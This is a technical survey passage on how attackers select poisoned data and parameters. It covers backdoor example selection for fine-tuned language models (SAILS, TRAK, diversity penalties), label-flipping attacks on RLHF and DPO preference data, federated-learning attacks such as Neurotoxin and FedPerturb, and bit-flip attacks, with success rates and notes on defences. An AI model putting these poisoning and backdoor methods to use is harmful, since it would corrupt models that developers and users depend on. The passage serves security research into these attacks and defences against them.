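The greedy search in the refusal setting gives the clearest evidence that poisoned examples interact. It tried every possible addition at each step, and the sets it chose had an attack success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples with the best individual results achieved 49% together, and four copies of the single best example achieved 0%.

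The jump from 0% to 76% could occur even if the examples did not interact. Each example could move the model the same amount towards the target response, but ASR may stay at zero until the model is close to producing that response, then rise quickly. If that were the whole explanation, though, the four best individual examples would make the best set, and four copies of the best one would do at least as well.

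TRAK also scored single examples inaccurately. The correlation between its scores and the examples' measured individual effects was 0.52 in the refusal setting, 0.23 in the command setting and −0.17 in the compliance setting, where less effective examples tended to get higher scores. Its poor sets are therefore due partly to inaccurate individual scores and partly to adding those scores up.

Another test by Muhamed and colleagues suggests that the first problem may be the larger one. They tried a simple scorer that averages the feature vectors of the examples in a set and applies a linear formula to the average. For sets of a fixed size, this is the same as adding up a separate score for each example, so it cannot represent redundancy or complementarity. After training on about 500 random sets, it ranked unseen sets about as well as more flexible scorers in the refusal and command settings,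 and slightly worse in the compliance setting. Much of SAILS's advantage over influence may therefore come from learning from real training runs rather than from modelling interactions. However, random sets seldom contain near-copies, so this test probably understates how much interactions matter once a search starts to favour similar examples.

*Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* uses a mask-based method that also falls between scoring examples and scoring sets, because interactions between the selected images can affect its choice only when the proxy model trains further on them.

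### Over-optimised scores and diversity penalties

A larger pool can make an attack less successful, even though it contains every example in the smaller one. When Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool for SmolLM from 900 to 50,000 examples, the TRAK scores of the selected sets rose, but the ASR of the best of ten audited sets fell from 36% to 16%. With SAILS, ASR rose from 60% to 68%.

This happens because every estimate contains errors, and selecting the highest scores also selects the largest overestimates. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the top ones rank highly because of error. Editing an example's text to raise its score was just as unreliable. The edits roughly doubled the TRAK score in all three LLaMA settings, but ASR rose only for refusal, from 38% to 69%, and stayed between 9% and 13% in the other two.

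A learned scorer has the same weakness. Muhamed and colleagues trained a language model to write poisoned examples for SmolLM that the scorer would rate highly. With a fixed scorer, the attack success rate stopped improving at 28% after about 1,470 fine-tuning runs. When they retrained the scorer on new results, the rate reached 56% after about 1,020 runs.

The cheapest protection against near-copies is a diversity penalty. The attacker builds the set one example at a time and each time adds the candidate with the highest value of

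(1 − λ) sᵢ − λ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)

where sᵢ = the candidate's TRAK score, gᵢ = its gradient, j runs over the examples already in the set, and λ = the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary TRAK selection, and at λ = 1 only variety counts.

In the full-scale refusal test, ASR was between 3% and 6% without a penalty and reached 76% with the best combination of λ and pool size. SAILS reached 80%, so a simple penalty closed almost all of the gap. For the command backdoor, the best combination reached 49%, compared with 69% for SAILS. Variety alone did worse than TRAK alone on refusal. The best λ changed with pool size, so the attacker needs further training runs to find it.

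The penalty treats all similarity as redundancy and cannot reward examples that complement each other. The pair terms in Heo and colleagues' formula both penalize redundancy and reward complementary examples, and their weight is derived from the curvature of the loss instead of tuned by trial and error. DFCS, the clustering method for images, takes the opposite approach to TRAK by aiming for coverage without estimating how useful any image is.

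The strongest sets were varied. The best greedy set for refusal had one request each about astronomy, literature, proverbs and current events. But subject matter was not the only factor. The refusal and command settings used the same pool and trigger, but none of the ten examples most typical of strong refusal sets appeared among the best ones for the command backdoor. A set that works well for one target response may therefore work poorly for another.

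### Other models and more clean data

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether selected sets also work on other models. They took ten sets that SAILS had chosen for LLaMA-3-8B and ten random sets, and tested each on nine models. The best SAILS set beat the best random set on six of the nine models for refusal, four for the command backdoor and six for compliance. These comparisons used triggered loss, not ASR, and some of the differences were tiny. Sixteen wins out of 27 is not far from what chance would give, so the evidence for transfer is weak.

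Access to the victim's own model does not appear to improve influence rankings. The researchers computed TRAK on each of ten models and tried every resulting set on all ten. For every target and every backdoor, the best set came from the gradients of a model other than the victim. One of the nine other models would usually produce the best set by chance, but if the victim's own gradients were especially informative, they should have produced it at least sometimes.

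Doubling the clean data while keeping the same poisoned sets reduced ASR to 0% for both SAILS and the influence rankings in all three settings. This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly depends on the size of the dataset, both in fine-tuning and in training from scratch. One likely reason is that Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest budgets at which the attacks worked, so a little dilution was enough to stop them.

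How much extra clean data weakens the attacks also depends on the training method. The main experiments computed each step from the entire dataset, so doubling the clean data roughly halved the weight of every poisoned example while the number of steps stayed the same. Most developers instead compute each step from a small batch. When Muhamed and colleagues used batches of 32, the attacks partly survived the extra clean data, and SAILS reached 71% in one of its runs. They attribute this to the randomness of the batches. A simpler explanation may be that a poisoned example makes up one thirty-second of its batch however large the dataset is, and still appears once in every pass.

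### Testing with random sets

A test with randomly chosen examples measures a typical attack rather than a strong one. In the smaller refusal test, a developer who tried a few random sets would have seen an ASR of about 4% and might have concluded that four poisoned examples were harmless. But the set SAILS found with 1,500 runs had an ASR of 72%.

A small test of the shopping agent could easily have missed the danger. More than half of the 750 random pairs had no effect, but one in twenty had an ASR of 66% or higher. A developer who tried ten random pairs would have had about a 60% chance of missing every pair in that top group. Testing more random sets and reporting the best result, along with the number of runs, would already be an improvement.

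A developer is also better placed than most attackers to run a search like SAILS. The search requires the clean data, or something close to it, and hundreds of fine-tuning runs under the victim's settings. Someone who slips a few examples into a public dataset has neither, so the 72% is better read as a worst case than as a forecast. Computing cost is not much of an obstacle, since 1,500 runs of the smaller test take about 76 hours on one processor and cost roughly $75 to $150.

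The gap between random and selected sets is probably smaller at larger poison budgets, where random sets often succeed too. Muhamed and colleagues did not test their sets against defences designed to detect poisoned examples. A defence that stops random sets may fail against selected ones. Selected sets may instead be easier to detect if their examples share a recognisable style, such as short requests to describe or summarise something.

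## Choosing which preference labels to flip

Developers usually finish training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who supplies those judgements can corrupt the model by reversing some of them, without writing any text. The attacker has to choose which ones to reverse.

### Preference data and DPO

A preference dataset consists of prompts, each with two answers and a label that marks one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model on these pairs. It gives each answer a score r and predicts that people will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

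σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid function σ rises from 0 to 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the starting model.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because it computes the score from the language model itself:

r(y) = β log (π(y) / π₀(y))

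where π(y) = the probability that the current model gives to answer y, π₀(y) = the probability under the starting model, and β = a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its start. For a pair with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). Training raises m.

Flipping the label turns m into −m and changes nothing else. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that this is the most realistic attack at this stage, because a hired annotator can set labels but cannot edit prompts or answers. Honest annotators also disagree, so a single flipped label is hard to tell from an unusual opinion.

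The simplest rule is to choose preference pairs by topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds the pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels.

### RankPoison

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, published an early method for choosing flips more carefully. The attacker wants the model to give longer answers, which cost more because providers charge by length, without making it noticeably less safe. The method, RankPoison, has three steps:

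1. Keep the pairs whose preferred answer is the shorter one.
2. Score both answers with a clean reward model and keep the pairs with the smallest gap, up to 25% of the training data.
3. Flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the training data.

The first step protects the attacker's goal, since flipping any other pair would reward shorter answers. The second protects the model's safety training. If d is the gap between the two rewards, a swap changes the clean reward model's loss on that pair by

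|−log σ(d) + log σ(−d)| = |d|

A small gap therefore means that the clean reward model rates the two answers as about equally safe, so swapping them teaches a model trained on the pair little about harm. The third step uses the budget on the pairs that teach it the most about length.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested RankPoison on LLaMA-7B. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the attacker flipped random pairs that had passed the first step. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% for the clean model to 9.9% with RankPoison and 13.7% with random flips. The reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer was 69.9% for the clean and random versions and 69.0% for RankPoison, so a developer who checked only that figure would probably have missed both attacks.

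### Ranking by DPO score

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants to undo a model's safety training. The experiments used 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness and three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The attacker swaps preference labels in both versions of the attack, and in the backdoor version also adds a trigger to the prompt.

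The paper compares four selection rules. One ranks pairs by their DPO score, which is the margin m under a model trained on clean data. The attacker selects the pairs with the highest scores, which are those the clean model ranks correctly with the most confidence. A second rule, a variant of the first, starts from a larger set of high-scoring pairs, clusters their prompts by meaning and draws evenly from the clusters. A third, gradient projection, ranks pairs by how far their gradients extend along the average gradient of the data.

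| Rule | Poison share for a backdoor | Poison share without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% to 5% | 50% |
| DPO score | about 0.5% | 25% |
| DPO score with semantic diversity | no improvement on DPO score | not reported |
| Gradient projection | more than DPO score, less than random | not reported |

RankPoison's filter keeps pairs with a small reward gap, whereas the DPO score selects pairs with a large one, because RankPoison has to preserve the safety training and the DPO attack has to reverse it.

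Poisoning the 0.5% of the data (about 212 pairs) chosen by DPO score was about as harmful as poisoning 4% at random on one measure, but not on another. With Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 for the 0.5% attack and 3.43 for the 4% attack. On a second scale, based on a clean reward model, the two attacks scored 2.46 and 3.02. When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the data, neither way of choosing pairs had much effect.

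Gradient projection uses more information than the DPO score, so its weaker result needs explaining. The gradient of one pair's loss is

−β σ(−m) b, where b = ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)

and after a swap it is +β σ(m) b. Suppose the clean model has a margin of 4 on one pair and −1 on another. With the original labels, the weights σ(−m) are 0.02 and 0.73, so the second pair looks far more influential. After a swap the weights are 0.98 and 0.27, and the first pair pulls harder. If the attacker computes gradients from the clean labels, as the paper's description suggests, gradient projection tends to overlook the pairs that become most powerful once flipped. The DPO score finds them directly. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect something similar, namely that the score works because it maximises error on the clean task.

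Adding gradient projection to selection by DPO score weakened the backdoor on Mistral 7B. Flipping the top 1% of examples by DPO score alone gave a backdoor score of 4.57, but taking the top 5% by DPO score and using gradient projection to narrow them to 1% gave 2.82. This is weak evidence against gradient alignment in general, because the method uses the average gradient of the clean data, which shows what the model still has to learn and need not match the attacker's objective.

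Simple rules have also worked well in attacks on reward models. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) found that ranking pairs by distance often matched gradient-based selection and sometimes clearly beat it, but the best rule varied between control, recommendation and text tasks.

An attacker who lacks the victim's model may struggle to use the DPO score. The highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, but Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. Poison chosen by DPO score was also easier to filter out in one test, where removing the 10% of the data with the lowest loss caught about 60% of it but missed most of the poison chosen by the other two rules tested.

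### Why a flip has a constant effect

In the example above, the weights for each pair add up to 1 (0.02 + 0.98 and 0.73 + 0.27). Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) build a theory of label flipping on this fact in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. The earlier paper *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analysed attackers who add new pairs and left flipping as an open problem.

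The theory covers log-linear models, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(y)). Here ψ(y) is a fixed list of features of the prompt and answer, and training changes only θ. Let d = ψ(y⁺) − ψ(y⁻). Both answers share a prompt, so their normalising constants cancel and the margin is

m = β d·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ = the starting parameters. The gradient of the pair's loss is −β σ(−m) d with the original label and +β σ(m) d after a swap. Subtracting the first from the second gives

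β d (σ(m) + σ(−m)) = β d

The gradients before and after the label is flipped both depend on the current parameters θ, but their difference does not. Flipping the label therefore adds the same vector, v = βd, to the gradient throughout training.

Another reason the DPO score works is that v·(θ − θ₀) = m in a log-linear model, so the flips with the highest scores push the parameters furthest back along the direction clean training moved them. For an attacker who only wants to undo that training, the score already measures the direction of a flip's effect as well as its size.

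### Selection as sparse approximation

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, including a penalty that keeps the parameters near θ₀. The penalty ensures that the loss has a single minimum, where the gradient is zero. Training on the flipped data therefore ends at θ† exactly when the flips cancel g†. The attacker has to

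minimise Σ xᵢ so that Σ xᵢ vᵢ = −g†, with each xᵢ equal to 0 or 1

where xᵢ = 1 means flipping pair i. This is a sparse approximation problem, in which the aim is to build a target vector from as few members of a fixed collection as possible. An attacker who accepts a near miss requires only that the remainder, the distance between the sum and the target, is at most ε. The trained parameters then lie within ε/c of θ†, where c measures how sharply the loss curves at its flattest. Deciding whether any set of flips succeeds is NP-hard in general.

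Suppose there are two features, the target −g† is (1, 1), and the candidate flips add A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.8).

| Flips | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.41 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| C | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.28 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 0 |
| A and C | (1.8, 0.8) | 0.82 |
| B and C | (0.8, 1.8) | 0.82 |
| A, B and C | (1.8, 1.8) | 1.13 |

C is the best single flip, but the exact solution does not include it. The attacker has to choose the flips together even though their gradient shifts add up exactly, unlike the effects of the poisoned sets discussed earlier.

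### Two ways to search

Binary matching pursuit chooses flips greedily. At each step, it selects the flip whose vector best matches the direction of the remainder and subtracts that vector, stopping when the remainder is small or the budget runs out. In the example, it selects C first. With a budget of two, it then adds A or B, which raises the remainder from 0.28 to 0.82. The published rule also ignores the sign of the match, so it can select a flip whose vector points away from the remainder.

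Yang, Xu and Lai prove that the method finds a true solution of K flips when the vectors point in sufficiently different directions. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, and the shortest and longest vectors have lengths b and B, an exact solution requires

μ < b / ((2K − 1)B)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.29 for K = 2, but A and C have a cosine of 0.71, so the guarantee does not apply.

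The lattice method starts by allowing any whole number of copies of each vector. The possible sums form a regular grid, or lattice, and mathematicians have standard algorithms for finding a grid point near a target. On its own this could produce impossible answers, such as flipping one label three times, and it would not try to use few flips. The method therefore gives each vector an extra coordinate of size M, which changes the quantity to minimise to

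(remainder)² + M² Σ zᵢ²

where zᵢ = the number of copies of vector i. When every zᵢ is 0 or 1, the second term is M² times the number of flips. The algorithm then replaces the vectors by shorter, more nearly perpendicular combinations that generate the same grid, and rounds the target to a nearby grid point one coordinate at a time.

The best choice of flips depends on M. In the example, the objective to minimize is 2M² if the attack flips A and B, 0.08 + M² if it flips C and 2 if it flips nothing. Flipping A and B, the exact solution, is best when M is below about 0.28, flipping C is best from there to about 1.39, and flipping nothing is best above that. No single value of M works for every dataset, and the grid algorithms find only approximate answers.

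Yang, Xu and Lai tested both methods on real preference data, using a log-linear model on top of a frozen text encoder. With 50 pairs and seven flips, both methods recovered the exact set of flips. The lattice method took 0.7 seconds and matching pursuit took about 1/7,000 of a second. With 401 pairs and ten flips, matching pursuit did better on pairs selected to have different directions than on random pairs.

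These tests are easier than a real attack because the researchers picked random flips first and used their sum as the target, so a solution always existed. In a real attack, there may be no set of flips that produces the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker may not need to find the exact set, though, because when the methods recovered the wrong flips, the trained model usually ended up almost as close to the intended one.

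### Goals that K flips cannot reach

The same geometry can rule out attacks. If every feature vector has length at most 1, each flip moves the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

(‖g†‖ − ε) / 2β

flips. A sharper limit takes account of direction. The combined length of K flips is at most

B √(K + μK(K − 1))

If ‖g†‖ − ε is larger than this limit, no set of K flips can bring the remainder down to ε, whichever search method the attacker uses. With B = 1, μ = 0.2 and ten flips, the limit is 5.3, compared with 10 if all the vectors pointed the same way. A third certificate replaces the formula with √K times the largest factor by which the matrix of all the vectors can stretch an input.

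The certificates can rule out an attack, but failing to rule one out does not show that one exists. They may also be weak on ordinary data. In the random sample of 401 real pairs, μ was 0.81, which raises the limit for ten flips of length 1 to 9.1. Each certificate also covers only one set of target parameters, while an attacker may be satisfied with any of many harmful models.

The first bound suggests that a lower β protects the model, since each flip has less effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made models more vulnerable in practice, because it lets the model move further from its starting point. The bound holds g† fixed, but g† changes with β, so the two results need not conflict.

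### Beyond log-linear models

In a neural network, flipping a label still shifts the gradient by exactly βb, but b changes as the network trains. An attacker can compute the vectors at θ† and look for flips that cancel the gradient there, but the gradient may also be zero at many other points, and training may end at one of those. If the flips leave a small gradient at θ†, training is no longer guaranteed to end nearby. With a separate reward model, a version of the constant shift holds if the reward is linear in fixed features, but reinforcement learning adds a second stage that the theory does not cover.

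Kusaka and colleagues tested how much the linear theory helps with real language models. If only the sum of the shifts matters, an attacker can replace one set of flips with a smaller set that has the same sum. Their method allows fractional flips, which turns the search into an easily solved linear programme, and then rounds the answer. They applied this method to the flips RankPoison had chosen, using the model's initial features, and then trained the whole model with DPO.

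On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, the method removed 20% to 30% of the flips. On one of 73,907 pairs it removed 8% to 13%, and on a small dataset with fewer training pairs than features it removed none. This fits the theory, since many sets can share a sum only when pairs greatly outnumber features. With fewer flips, the attack was weaker on the largest dataset, where Phi-3.5-mini's answers grew by 27% instead of 55% and the effect also shrank for both Llama 2 models. On the middle dataset, the effect stayed about the same for two models and grew for the third.

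Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, use a local version of the gradient calculation for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their attacker flips no labels. Instead, the attacker contributes correctly labelled pairs with faint noise in the images, optimised to make the model give a wrong answer about other, unaltered images. The attacker then ranks the altered pairs by a preference displacement score:

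s = −β σ(−m) a·b

where a = the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer over the attacker's answer on the target images. A high score means that one training step on the pair weakens that preference. Before training m is 0 for every pair, so the ranking depends only on a·b. For a single small step the scores add up, so taking the highest ones is optimal.

The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-VL-2B on three tasks: confusing two politicians, two car colours and two traffic-light signals.

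| Poison | Politicians, 2% poisoned | Cars, 5% poisoned | Traffic lights, 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, random choice | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Altered images, highest scores | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered images, flipped labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Most of the effect came from the optimised noise, and selection added six or seven points. Random noise succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. Selection could make little difference in the car test because a 5% budget is about 614 pairs and the pool held only 1,090, so a random draw would contain more than half of the highest scorers.

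The scores also change during training. Jian and Yang found that the scores closely predicted the effect of one step, but the selected pairs' scores had fallen by the end of training on all three tasks. In the car test, the pairs with the highest initial scores still kept their advantage over random pairs through three passes of training.

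## Choosing individual parameters by magnitude or importance

An attacker who controls a client in federated learning can choose which coordinates of the client's update to corrupt, and the best choice depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker planting a backdoor has reason to avoid the coordinates that honest clients change most, because the backdoor is more useful if it survives after the attacker leaves. If the aim is to ruin the whole model, it is better to concentrate on the coordinates that the model's accuracy depends on.

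### Avoiding the coordinates that honest clients change

Honest clients overwrite some of the attacker's changes sooner than others. Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight, which the attacker has raised from 0.2 to 0.8. Honest updates will tend to move the weight back toward 0.2 if it also matters for ordinary inputs, but it may stay near 0.8 for a long time if honest clients rarely change it.

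Honest updates are very uneven, with a few coordinates accounting for most of the length of the combined gradient. *Neurotoxin* keeps the backdoor out of those coordinates. The attacker can't see the next round's honest gradient, but every client can work out the last one from the models it downloads, and the two are probably similar. The method has three steps:

1. Rank the coordinates of the last combined gradient by absolute size and put the largest k% in a mask.
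2. Train on the poisoned data, setting the masked coordinates of the gradient to zero at every step.
3. Send the resulting update to the server.

Here is an example with five coordinates and k = 40, so that the mask covers two of them:

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last combined gradient | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Backdoor gradient | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
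| Backdoor gradient after masking | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

The mask removes coordinates 1 and 4 from the backdoor gradient. These coordinates make up 96% of the squared length of the honest gradient and about half that of the backdoor gradient. The attacker therefore learns the backdoor more slowly, but honest training is less likely to erase it.

Neurotoxin's algorithm sets the top k% of coordinates to zero, so with k = 5 the attacker can still change the other 95%. Later papers sometimes misdescribe this mask. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes Neurotoxin as changing only the bottom k% of coordinates, which would confine the attacker to the least active 5%. The confusion probably comes from the original paper, which uses the phrase "bottom-k%" for the coordinates that the attacker may change.

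The measurements make sense only under the second interpretation. The table shows the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds until its success rate falls to 50% or lower. The model predicted the next word in Reddit comments, and the attacker had taken part in 80 rounds.

| Share of coordinates masked | Trigger set 1 | Trigger set 2 | Trigger set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44 | 78 | 124 |
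| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 3% | 122 | 187 | 292 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Masks of 25% or more mostly did worse than no mask, presumably because the attacker could no longer train the backdoor well. This suggests that k is the share of parameters the attacker cannot change, because a larger k would otherwise give the attacker more freedom and bring results closer to the baseline.

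### How much longer the backdoor lasts

The best-known result comes from a shorter attack on the same task. Ten of 8,000 devices took part in each round, and the attacker controlled one of the ten for 40 rounds. The server limited the length of every update. With a 5% mask, the backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy for 67 rounds, compared with 11 for the baseline. It lasted 70 rounds instead of 17 with a second set of triggers, and 54 instead of 18 with a third.

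The mask helps most when honest clients would otherwise erase the backdoor quickly. A trigger made of common words is hard to preserve because honest clients train on the same words. When the trigger was a single common word, the backdoor lasted 122 rounds with the mask and 32 without it. With a three-word trigger, it lasted 123 and 78 rounds, respectively. The mask added little for GPT-2, a larger language model, or for a film-review classifier, where the baseline backdoor was already easy to insert.

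Some evidence also suggests that the method works for the intended reason. On CIFAR-10, the sharpest curvature of the backdoor's loss was 210 with a 5% mask and 899 without one. Lower curvature means that later changes to the parameters harm the backdoor less.

Even so, 67 rounds is short compared with the roughly 2,000 rounds of training that preceded the attack. The backdoor may be gone before anyone uses the model unless the attacker inserts it near the end of training. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) lists Neurotoxin among the attacks that improved durability but describes long-term durability as underexplored.

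Small amounts of random noise, which a server can add to protect privacy, reduced the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41. The baseline's lifespan fell only from 17 to 13. Noise affects every coordinate equally, so it removes part of the advantage of using coordinates that honest clients leave alone. Another defence applies only the largest coordinates of the combined update, which are roughly the ones that Neurotoxin avoids. This weakened the attack but did not stop it.

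### Concentrating on important weights

An attacker who wants to do untargeted damage without being filtered out can make only a limited total change. If the attacker spreads that change evenly over millions of weights, each weight moves very little.

To make a network forget what it has learned, *OBLIVION* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) ranks its weights by the importance scores used in elastic weight consolidation, a method for reducing forgetting. Networks trained on several tasks in turn tend to forget the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight is to what the network has already learned and penalises changes to the important ones.

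The importance of a weight w is the second derivative of the loss:

I_w = ∂²L/∂w²

Near a minimum the gradient is close to zero. If interactions between weights are ignored, moving each weight w by d_w then raises the loss by about

½ Σ I_w d_w²

In the paper's example, five weights have importance scores of 10, 3, 8, 15 and 2. Moving all five by 1 raises the loss by about 19. If the attacker puts the same total squared change into only the two weights with the highest scores, each moves by about 1.6 and the loss rises by about 31.

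Putting the entire change into the fourth weight would be even better by this formula, but a server that drops extreme values at each coordinate would then remove the whole attack. The attacker therefore has to spread the change across more than one weight. In most of the tests, OBLIVION altered the top 10% of weights.

OBLIVION adds to existing attacks, which push a normal-looking update in a harmful direction while keeping it close to the other updates. It also smooths the updates by averaging them with updates from earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues added it to three attacks and tested them on three datasets against four robust aggregation rules, with a fifth of the clients malicious. In eight of the nine combinations of attack and dataset, OBLIVION lowered the model's accuracy by a further 3.5 to 8.1 percentage points on average. In the ninth, the average was 19.5 points, mainly because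 of one case in which accuracy fell from 69.0% to at most 29.8%.

Much of this came from the smoothing. On a dataset of customer purchases, choosing the weights alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, smoothing alone lowered it by 5.9, and the two together lowered it by 6.4. The benefit of choosing weights was more consistent, but it could also weaken an attack. Against Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close to their neighbours, smoothing one of the attacks lowered accuracy by 22.1 points, but by only 1.3 when Zhang and colleagues also prioritised the important weights.

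To save time, the importance scores were calculated in the first round and reused for the rest of training. The important weights may well have changed during training, so recalculating the scores might have worked better.

The best number of weights depended on the defence. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the attack known as Min-Max:

| Weights altered | Accuracy with trimmed mean | Accuracy with Multi-Krum |
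|---|---|---|
| All, equally (Min-Max alone) | 36.2% | 59.8% |
| Top 10% | 29.5% | 58.0% |
| Top 30% | 30.3% | 50.1% |
| Top 50% | 37.2% | 52.3% |

The trimmed mean is computed separately for each coordinate, which Zhang and colleagues suggest makes it better at filtering out the enlarged changes when there are many of them. Against Multi-Krum, which measures the distance between whole updates, the attack did the most damage with a broader selection of parameters.

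### Altering less than 1% of the model

*FedPerturb* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) alters a far smaller part of each update. Many defences evaluate an update as a whole, by its length or direction, and the attack exploits this. If an update has a length of 20 and the chosen coordinates alone have a length of 1, making those coordinates ten times larger raises the total length only to about 22.

The attacker first trains the malicious clients honestly, then reverses and enlarges the chosen coordinates. It uses one of two strategies to choose them, depending on whether the network uses batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale the outputs of other layers, using a running record of those outputs' mean and variance.

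- In networks with batch normalisation, the attacker picks one of the last few convolutional layers at random in each round. Within it, the attacker alters the 2% of filters with the largest norms. For ResNet-18, this is less than 0.5% of all parameters.
- In networks without it, the attacker alters only the biases of the final layer. A bias is a constant added to the score for a class, so a ten-class model has just ten of them.

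The first strategy can set off a feedback loop. If a layer's outputs become s times larger, their variance becomes about s² times larger. Clients send their variance records to the server along with their weights, so updates become longer and let the attacker make a bigger change in the next round. The parameters soon grow so large that the model stops working.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the attack, with 10 of 50 clients malicious. ResNet-18 has batch normalisation and AlexNet does not.

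| Defence | What it examines | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Each coordinate separately | 87% → 88% | 68% → 68% |
| Multi-Krum | Distances between updates | 87% → 32% | 68% → 68% |
| SignGuard | Signs and length of the update | 87% → 10% | 69% → 47% |
| DnC | Outliers in a sample of coordinates | 88% → 10% | 69% → 34% |
| Centred clipping | Size of the change | 88% → 10% | 70% → 11% |
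| FLAME | Direction of the update | 87% → 34% | 69% → 67% |
| FLTrust | Direction relative to a trusted update | 87% → 10% | 69% → 68% |

With ten classes, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The median, the simplest defence in the table, was the only one to protect both models completely. It takes the middle value at each coordinate, and ten malicious clients cannot move that value far when there are forty honest ones. However, the Min-Max attack reduced the ResNet-18 model's accuracy to 72% when the server used the median, so the median isn't necessarily the best defence in general.

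Attacks on small models were easier to detect, because a few altered weights make up a larger share of the update. In a network with only 37,000 parameters, FLAME stopped the attack, and so did FLTrust at a low learning rate.

The attack tended to work either fully or hardly at all. One malicious client out of 50 was enough to ruin ResNet-18 under three of the defences, but had almost no effect on VGG-11, which also uses batch normalisation. When the attack works, anyone who checks the model's accuracy will notice.

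Jin and colleagues compared FedPerturb with other attacks, but not with a version that makes the same changes to randomly chosen parameters. One of their tests suggests that the exact choice of filters matters little. On ResNet-18, the attack almost always succeeded when the attacker altered anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of the chosen layer's filters. The layer's position, just before batch normalisation, probably matters more than how the filters inside it are ranked.

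### Choosing neurons again in each round

A ranking from one round may be out of date by the next. Aristodemou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning*, tested whether repeating the ranking helps. Their attack, Delphi, is meant to make a classifier's predictions less certain. The attacker ranks the neurons in the first hidden layer by the norm of their gradients, takes the top five or ten, and searches for new weights for them that would lower the probability of the correct class to 0.25 and spread the rest evenly over the other classes.

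When every client had similar data, reselecting the neurons each round lowered the model's confidence, while attacking the same neurons throughout had no visible effect. Aristodemou and colleagues think the fixed neurons were unimportant and later layers learned to ignore them. When some clients had much more data than others, attacking the same neurons did more harm. The researchers still conclude that reselecting them each round is better.

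These tests used only six clients, two of them malicious. They did not include randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so they cannot show how much the gradient ranking contributes. The damage also depends heavily on what the attacker does with the chosen neurons. In a test without federated learning, one search method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.8% to 24.4%, while another reduced it only to 69.5%.

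### Tampering with stored weights

An attacker who can alter a trained model in a computer's memory does not need to take part in training. Memory stores each weight as bits, and certain hardware faults can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The attacker can usually flip only a few bits, so choosing which ones to flip matters even more than choosing which parameters to change in an update.

The standard approach uses the gradient. For a small change Δw to one weight, the loss changes by about

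ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) Δw

so a weight with a large gradient is a promising target. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, ranked bits by gradient and cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 flips. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%. This gap between selected and random targets is much wider than in most experiments with training examples.

The size of the possible change matters as well as the gradient, because some bit flips can double a weight and others barely change it. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, score flips by multiplying the size of the gradient by the largest change a flip can make while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. They then test the 100 highest-scoring flips on real questions and keep the most harmful.

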